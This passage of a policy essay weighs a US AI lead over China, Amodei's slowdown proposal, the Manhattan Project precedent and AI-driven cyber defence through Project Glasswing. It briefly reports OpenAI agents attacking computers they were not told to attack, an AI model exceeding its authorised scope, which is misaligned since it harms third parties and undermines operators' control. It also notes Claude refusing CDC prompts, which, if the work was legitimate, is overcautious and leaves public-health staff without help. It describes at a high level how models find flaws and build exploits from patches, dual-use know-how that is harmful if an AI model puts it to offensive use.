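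Anthropic expects the opposite, that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and give the United States leverage in negotiations. That might be true once the advantage existed, but the danger is greatest while China can still prevent it. Premise 1 implies that this danger is more serious, because the more decisive powerful AI would be, the stronger China's reason to act before it arrives. China would have to believe that sabotage could work without starting a ruinous war, so an attack is far from certain. But if supporters of the argument value the lead because it would be decisive, they can't also assume that China will treat it as harmless.

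Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. A lead makes that threat stronger, but insisting on a permanent lead would rule out the agreement.

Bauschard also asks what "leading in AI" means, since one country might have the best model on benchmarks while another has more robots, more factories and wider use of AI in its institutions. He is right that premise 1 leaves out the steps between a better model and a fielded weapon. Those steps take little time for hacking, because a model that can find flaws in software is already most of the weapon. They take much longer for drones and missiles, and a lead of a few months could disappear before anyone had used it to build anything.

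Parrack offers a better answer than the developers do. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States, with nine times the computing power, could still run about nine times as many copies in its economy and, if necessary, in its armed forces. On this account, a lead in chips matters much more than a few months' lead in models. The United States could therefore slow its research and keep most of its advantage, as long as it kept its chips and kept using the models it had.

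### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei thought AI development should slow down. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers they had not been told to attack. Amodei proposed to "pace" the frontier, slowing progress without halting it. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

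Bauschard describes Amodei's essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing more would let those projects pull ahead. A lead of several months allows only a small slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

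The first reactions from governments were poor. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering", that President Trump had shown no interest, and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Singer thought China's position might change as its companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. By late November there had been a little progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators.

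The second essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace of frontier development generally. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident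 had forced the delay, and adds that the company will extend it if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

This is some evidence for premise 3, because a leading developer voluntarily gave up time for safety. But the delay was only a quarter of the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had imagined. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own 14 days is less than a quarter of even the shorter period. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to cost much.

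Anthropic was also using up its own lead over OpenAI and Google, while only a law or an agreement among the companies could use up the national lead over China. Karpf observes that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. A speed limit shared by all the companies does tend to keep the leader in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but points out that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

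The timing also counts against the claim that safety needs a long lead. Anthropic began to slow down because the evidence of danger had become hard to ignore, even though the United States was only months ahead, far less than the 12 to 24 months the company had hoped for in May. Parrack argues that slowing down might delay the United States little or not at all overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If he is right, much of the safety work saves as much time as it takes, and developers could do it even in a fairly close race.

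A lead still lets democracies pause for longer if they need to, but in September the president of the leading democracy was not interested in slowing down.

### From a lead to a military supply contract

If a democratic lead does make catastrophe less likely, despite these doubts, then the argument supports policies that protect the lead. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor policymakers could control. Export controls restrict that access directly. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to Rhodium Group, stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in data centres abroad. Better security at AI developers in democracies and action against distillation would also protect the lead.

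A safe slowdown in AI development may depend on China. Rhodium Group reasons that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can safely accept one only if China slows down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise makes Chinese restraint a condition. Washington could pursue both a slowdown and Chinese restraint without supplying AI models to the Pentagon.

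Supplying models to the military does little to lengthen the lead. A developer has already built a model by the time it reaches a classified network, and cancelling the contract would not bring Chinese models any closer. The contracts do bring in money, and developers may also need the government's help to keep foreign spies out, as Parrack suggests. But an intelligence agency can help guard a company without using the company's models in its own operations.

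Supporters of equipping governments can answer that a model in a company's data centre does not stop an invasion. That is premise 4, which needs its own evidence, as does premise 5. The Manhattan Project scientists made a similar bet when they built the first atomic bombs for a democracy to keep it ahead of Nazi Germany.

Equipping the military could undo some of the benefit of leading. In the race model, it would leave the lead unchanged but might raise the enmity, since a rival has more to fear from American AI once American forces are using it. With a lead of 0.3, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 percent. The real effect could be much smaller, because Chinese planners may already assume that the Pentagon will get whatever American companies build, in which case they would learn nothing new from the contracts.

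## The Manhattan Project scientists' bet on arming a democracy first

The scientists who started the Manhattan Project reasoned much as Amodei does now. They believed that a decisive weapon was becoming possible and that a dictatorship might get it first, so they helped a democracy build it. Their case is the closest precedent for the developers' argument, and declassified papers show what happened to their influence once the government had the weapon.

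### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt. Einstein (1939) wrote in the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* that a chain reaction in uranium now looked almost certain and that very powerful bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". One bomb, carried in by boat, might destroy a whole port. His evidence about Germany was thin. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and a Berlin institute was repeating American experiments. Einstein asked for a trusted go-between, a supply of uranium and money for research, but set no conditions on what the government might do with the results.

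Roosevelt set up a committee and gave the physicists $6,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates the full industrial effort to December 6, 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1942 the Army took charge and put General Leslie Groves in command.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that the "main motivation" for the American effort was the knowledge that German scientists were working on a bomb. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission, but it was out of date for most of the project. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and the Americans did not find this out until late 1944.

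Szilard had also tried to slow Germany down without arming anyone. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes how he and other physicists began withholding papers from publication in early 1940. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Published American results might have corrected the error, so secrecy among civilian scientists may have helped keep the bomb from Hitler.

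### Bohr and Rotblat object

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, heard General Groves, who was in charge of the project, remark over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalled the remark some forty years later in *Rotblat Account* and did not vouch for the exact words. But Groves himself testified in 1954 that he had run the project almost from the start on the basis that Russia was the enemy, whereas many of the scientists were building the bomb as a defence against Germany.

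Rotblat asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Their chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife.

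Rotblat listed the reasons other scientists gave for staying, none of which depended on Germany. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, some feared for their careers, and most, he thought, were content to let others decide.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, tried to change the policy. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, and in July 1944 he sent Roosevelt a memorandum, part of which he later published in *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He argued that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". Control would require countries to open their factories and military preparations to one another, and they would accept this only in return for a guarantee of common security. Bohr wanted to approach America's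 allies, including the Soviet Union, before anyone finished a bomb. In a second memorandum he warned that a late offer might look like "an attempt at coercion".

Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, listened with obvious irritation. Roosevelt was encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill met and rejected the idea. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". They also ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

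A few days later, Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, found the president worried about whether Bohr could be trusted. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, vouched for him. But Bush believed that Bohr wanted the Americans and British to control the bomb after the war and keep the peace on that basis, which is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush himself feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he didn't say so because a British official was in the room.

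After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the September agreement, so Congress could hardly have reviewed it. According to an editorial note to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy.

### The advice of 1945

Senior officials accepted much of what the scientists told them about the technology. Stimson (1945) told the new president, Harry Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other nation could build the bomb for some years but that the United States could not keep this position indefinitely. Bohr had concluded from the same facts that America should negotiate early. Stimson initially saw a bargaining advantage. According to the National Security Archive, in May he compared the American position in dealing with Moscow to "a royal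 straight flush". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, concluded at its May 31 meeting that the United States should try to keep nuclear superiority in case international relations got worse.

On June 11 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, made the opposing case. They predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. Secrecy would not help for long, they argued, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. A larger stockpile would not make America safe either, since a rival that feared being outgunned might strike first.

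Franck and colleagues proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They thought a surprise attack would make it very hard to persuade anyone that America wanted to abolish such weapons. If no agreement was possible, they advised against even an early demonstration, because secrecy would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

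Franck took the report to Washington the next day. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and historians are not sure Stimson ever read the report. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save.

Compton also sat on a panel of four scientists advising the Interim Committee, with Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On June 16 the panel wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". So the dispute was partly among scientists, and the government took the advice that agreed with its plans. It was less interested in the panel's other recommendation, to tell Russia,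 France and China about the bomb before using it and invite their ideas on cooperation. In July Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

Szilard made a last attempt with a petition dated July 17, which he and 69 colleagues signed. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) argued that Germany's defeat had removed the original danger and that America's lead brought an "obligation of restraint". He asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

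The petition had to go through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it passed from Compton to an army officer and then to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Oppenheimer had meanwhile talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists should not apply political pressure.

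Groves was also looking for a way to punish Szilard. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves, 1945), he wrote to Churchill's science adviser about one of Szilard's past meetings. Nothing came of it, but few of the petition's signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others refused on principle. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found lists sorting the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and infers that officials used them for retaliation.

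American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki three days later. Historians still argue about whether the bombings were necessary to end the war. The scientists who objected had no effect on the decision to use the bombs.

### International control and the arms race

The scientists had more success with Congress once they could speak in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have left atomic energy under strong military influence, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it to a civilian commission. During the campaign, Eugene Rabinowitch, the main drafter of the Franck Report, asked permission to publish it. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that officials cut purely political passages from it. A sentence they had blacked out in the original apparently warned that other nations might come to see America as "a nascent Germany".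 The 1946 Act also created a separate legal category for nuclear secrets, which denied the scientists much of the openness they wanted.

Oppenheimer was the main author of the American plan for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, accepted that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear". An international agency would own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer research to individual countries. The covering letter, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, gave a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons little chance of success.

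Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American version by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

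*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have drawn from this history, cites Boudreaux's lesson that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. That is a good criticism of Baruch's version, but Bohr's or Oppenheimer's might also have failed. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors into Soviet factories.

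The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee had been about right on the timing, while Groves had expected the Soviets to need as long as twenty years. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped shorten the time.

By the US government's declassified count, the American stockpile grew from 2 weapons at the end of 1945 to 50 in 1948, before the country had a nuclear rival. It reached 299 in 1950, 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, and peaked at 31,255 in 1967.

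Even Oppenheimer lost his role as a government adviser. In October 1949 a committee he chaired advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and three months later Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to deny him his security clearance, a day before it would have expired. The commission based its decision mainly on his Communist associations and his false statements to security officers, but his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the original charges.

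### Did the bet pay off?

No autocracy has ever had a monopoly on atomic bombs, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The United States had a monopoly for four years, and it did not attack the Soviet Union or force it out of Eastern Europe. This is some of the best historical evidence that a democracy can hold a decisive weapon and show restraint abroad. The evidence is weaker than it could be because, for most of that time, the United States had only a handful of bombs, too few to conquer the Soviet Union.

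Germany's failure to build a bomb makes it harder to judge how much credit the bet deserves. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, he "would have never lifted a finger". A defender of the bet can answer that Soviet physicists understood the basic science by 1940, so Stalin might eventually have had a monopoly if America had done nothing. But the American project also sped up the Soviet one by proving that a bomb was possible and giving spies information to steal, and nobody knows how much later a Soviet bomb would otherwise have come.

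Critics of the bet point to the arms race and to how little say the scientists had in it. They can add that the world avoided nuclear war partly by luck, since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to starting one. We can't judge how likely a nuclear war was just from the fact that none happened.

The bet insured against an autocratic monopoly but did not give the scientists influence over what came next. The AI developers' argument depends on both, because Amodei and OpenAI supply governments on the condition that they accept limits on use. Szilard had the most bargaining power in 1939, when the government had no programme of its own, but he asked for no terms. By July 1945 Groves no longer needed him. Terms might not have held anyway, since a wartime president could have ignored them, and Rotblat's departure from the project did not stop the work.

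### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The scientists' panel told Stimson that they had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy, whereas AI developers own their models. Developers can turn down a contract, sue the government and rely on revenue from other customers, and they keep training newer models that the government will want. This gives them more bargaining power than Szilard had, although the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months. Ownership also gives them a financial reason to supply the government, which the physicists mostly lacked.

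Atomic bombs have few uses and are hard to make. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the science behind them was no secret but building them required infrastructure, which is why Franck's committee could propose controlling them by tracking uranium ore. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but anyone who steals a finished model can copy it. The same model can draft a personnel memo, find a software flaw and help choose a target, so a developer can't easily supply only the harmless uses. But more than a billion people use AI, and its critics can argue in public, which Szilard could not do in 1945.

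The largest difference is that AI could be used to control a government's own citizens. A president cannot use an atomic bomb to read private messages, find the organisers of a protest or replace police officers who refuse an order. The bomb did shift power towards the presidency, because only the president can order its use, but it was never a practical tool for governing at home. America's restraint during its nuclear monopoly is therefore evidence about how a democracy treats foreign rivals, and we can't infer from it how an executive would use AI against domestic opponents.

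## What governments gain in defence against cyberattacks and pandemics

AI provides defensive uplift when it improves a defender's ability to prevent or survive attacks. This is the least disputed benefit of equipping governments, because even people who distrust the Pentagon tend to want hospitals protected from hackers and new diseases caught early. There is good evidence for it in computer security but little in biology. How far defensive uplift supports premise 4 depends on who does the defending.

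### How a model finds a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's makers don't yet know about.

To search a program for flaws, an engineer gives a model a copy of it on an isolated machine. The model maps the code and picks out the places where outside data comes in, such as the part of a video player that opens a file. It then looks for an assumption in the code that an attacker could break, such as that a file will never be longer than the space set aside for it. It writes an input that breaks the assumption, runs the program on that input and checks the result; a crash usually means that the flaw is real.

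Once a model has found a flaw, people take over. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, the company's staff or an outside security firm first reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. They check that nobody has already fixed it and send a report to the program's maintainers, who write a patch. Patching a serious bug takes two weeks on average. Users then have to install the patch, and a hospital or power company may need to test it first or wait until it can shut a system down.

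Defenders gain a lot from getting a model before attackers do, because an attacker with the same model can search the same code for vulnerabilities. Lawfare compares this head start to an "adaptation buffer", the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. But giving defenders a head start makes everyone else wait longer for the model's benefits.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

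In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release. According to the launch announcement for *Project Glasswing* (2026), it instead gave the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other launch partners, plus more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

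Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic reported that by May 22 about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

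The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports in *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* that only 3 of the 271 flaws warranted CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. But one entry can cover many bugs, and Mozilla often groups those that its own staff find. Neither number is a good guide to how dangerous the flaws were.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May the serious ones had got this far:

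| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws | 1,587 |
| Real, and as serious as Mythos had estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked, at their request) | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, a very good rate for automated bug-hunting, though Mythos often overrated their severity. The weak point is patching. Anthropic says that many reports were recent and that some maintainers patch without announcing it, but also that several maintainers were badly overstretched and some asked it to slow down.

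### Which agencies got the model

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects the US government's most sensitive ones. It was using Mythos by April 19, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to cut off Anthropic. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff. It got full access around June 10, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), at least seven weeks after the NSA started using Mythos.

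The results are mostly secret. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story, says that CISA's audits had found many vulnerabilities by July, but Reuters could not establish how serious they were. The NSA tested Mythos on Microsoft's software and liked the model's speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. The officials it cites did not say which bugs Mythos found, and it is unclear whether any agency has used the model for attacks.

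Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a milder account that an official gave the Associated Press. In a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this does not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even the milder account gives governments a strong reason to scan their classified systems before someone else does.

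In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to include organisations from more than 15 countries.

A government can also take defensive tools away. In June the White House ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling them for every customer until about the end of the month. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to reverse the order, arguing that it took tools away from defenders.

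### OpenAI, Google and the effect so far

The same experts wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Lawfare, the UK institute found that OpenAI's widely available GPT-5.5 might be even better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, found some of the same bugs as Mythos using older and open-weight models, though it took an expert to set them up. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a head start of months at most.

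OpenAI has a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the company's procedure for AI-found flaws, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Google has run a bug-finding agent called Big Sleep since 2024. Google's Project Zero team normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow companies but exposes the customers of any company that misses it.

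The clearest effect on public systems is an increase in repairs. Microsoft fixed a record of more than 600 vulnerabilities in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches. We can't tell from these figures whether fewer attacks succeed, which is what matters for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's update describes one thwarted crime, a fraudulent bank transfer of $1.5 million.

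### The same skill serves attackers

A patch shows an attacker which lines of code were faulty, but turning it into an attack used to take weeks. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos could do this with published patches, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) gives the results. The model could use 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, to crash the machine. It built 8 distinct exploits at roughly $2,000 each, the first within 31 minutes and the slowest in about 5.7 hours. It built another 8 exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

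Each flaw Glasswing fixes produces a patch that attackers can study, so anyone who installs updates slowly may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects more critical updates than the industry's patching systems can handle. The public catalogue of vulnerabilities is also under strain. A Microsoft manager, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that vulnerabilities now arrive "at an AI pace" while people still process them "at a human scale".

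The US government's clearinghouse for security flaws found by AI, Gold Eagle, began taking reports in July. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Criminals have started using the same methods. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that in May Google confirmed the first known case of attackers using AI to find a zero-day and build a working exploit. Restricting access helps only while the restrictions hold. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cites a Reuters report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor within weeks of its launch.

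Anthropic hopes that defenders will eventually have a permanent advantage, because developers can scan code before they release it. That seems plausible for browsers, which update themselves. A water company running twenty-year-old control software will benefit much later, if at all.

### Flaws that agencies keep secret

A company that finds a flaw in its own product has good reason to fix it, but an intelligence agency may prefer to leave the flaw unfixed so it can use it to break into the computers of foreign governments and terrorists.

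The US government makes this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process. When an agency learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known, it must normally submit the flaw to a review board, which weighs the value of fixing it against the value of using it. Depending on the board's decision, the government then tells the software's maker about the flaw or keeps it for its own operations. The White House's 2017 *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to "the public's interest in cybersecurity". The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) lists ten departments and agencies on the board, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department as well as the Pentagon and the CIA. The NSA, which has the most to gain from keeping flaws, is the board's secretariat.

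In 2017, a White House official said that the government disclosed about 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it acquired, and that a decision to keep one secret was "not a lifetime waiver" (FCW, *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy*, 2017). Outsiders have had little chance to check this. *Assessing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, Three Years After the VEP Charter* (Thompson, 2021) found that the government had not delivered the transparency it promised. According to the first public report, agencies disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023. They may use some of those they did not disclose for years, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

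Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to cripple computers around the world, including in many English hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch in March, after the NSA warned it about the flaw, but many of the victims had not installed it. Secrecy and slow patching therefore both contributed to the damage.

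AI could increase the number of flaws that agencies keep secret. An agency that finds 100 flaws a year and discloses 90 percent keeps 10 secret, but if it finds 1,000 and discloses the same share, it keeps 100. Ten agencies can debate a few dozen flaws a year, but they could hardly debate thousands. But a secret flaw is less valuable when rivals with similar models will soon find it too, which is a reason to disclose more. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge in vulnerabilities requires changes to the disclosure process. Without such changes, we can't assume that a flaw the NSA finds with Mythos will get fixed.

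### Defence against pandemics

Governments can use AI at several stages of biological defence, but results so far are modest and come mostly from specialised software rather than frontier models.

Defence against a pandemic starts with detecting it. Laboratories already sequence genetic material from patients and sewage to track known viruses, and software can flag unusual patterns in that data or in news reports. BlueDot, a Canadian company, used such software to warn its clients about the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. The warning did not stop the pandemic, because governments still had to act on it. Systems for spotting an entirely new pathogen in sewage early enough to contain it are mostly still being planned.

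If an outbreak looked deliberate, officials would want to know who caused it. In a public competition in 2020, teams trained models to guess which laboratory had designed a piece of DNA, and the winners clearly beat earlier methods. Unlike an attacker, though, the laboratories that designed the DNA weren't trying to hide, so these methods are still far from providing evidence that could support an accusation against a state.

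DNA-synthesis screening is meant to prevent biological attacks. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software missed many of them, and that a patch developed with the screening companies then caught most. The patch is a demonstrated defensive gain, but it takes a law to make every supplier screen its orders.

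Trials and manufacturing held up the response to Covid-19 more than vaccine design, which is where people expect the most from AI. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and trials and manufacturing took up most of the eleven months before US regulators authorised it. Amodei puts the usual regulatory path for a drug at seven to eight years and wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. He says only that such reforms "may help with biodefense". AI could also help officials choose which drugs and masks to stockpile, but someone would still have to buy them years in advance.

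Amodei also concedes that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in the most severe biological risks, and that a biological catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. Prevention matters more in biology because there is no way to protect people as quickly as a software company can send a fix to a billion devices. Intelligence agencies can contribute to prevention in ways that others can't. Amodei wants them to work with police across the coalition to track terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. A model that searches foreign intercepts for such a plot could be extremely valuable, but this use is still a proposal.

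### How much of this needs soldiers or spies?

Companies and software maintainers produced nearly all the measured gains. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, would get Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Those partners could use the model without a military contract. Since October, qualifying security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

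Most biological defence depends on health agencies, hospitals, laboratories and DNA suppliers. These organisations may need models with fewer restrictions, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when Claude refused its prompts. A developer can provide such models to a health agency without also supplying the armed forces.

Aspen Digital objects to developers deciding who gets early access and calls for public standards instead. That seems right, especially after the main civilian cyber agency waited two months for access. But the objection supports better access rules, and it doesn't justify favouring military customers over civilian ones.

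Some defensive work requires a government. A private company can't scan the Pentagon's classified networks, and an intelligence agency may know which flaws a foreign service is exploiting. Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, can disrupt attackers' machines. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American developer because nobody knows whose will be best next. The weaker version of premise 4 holds for this work because only the state can do it.

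The defensive argument would justify narrower access than the Pentagon received. A developer could let agencies scan their own systems and analyse foreign attacks, and require them to report any flaw they find in commercial software to its maker. Anthropic's Pentagon terms also permitted offensive cyber operations. A reporting rule would be hard to enforce on a classified network, where the developer can't see what the model finds.

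Civilian defence may need more patching more urgently than it needs wider access to frontier AI. Mythos had already found far more flaws than maintainers could fix, while President Trump was proposing to cut as much as $707 million from CISA's budget. Paying more engineers to write and install patches would probably have protected the public better than giving the model to another intelligence agency.

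## Government access to models as a way to judge their risks

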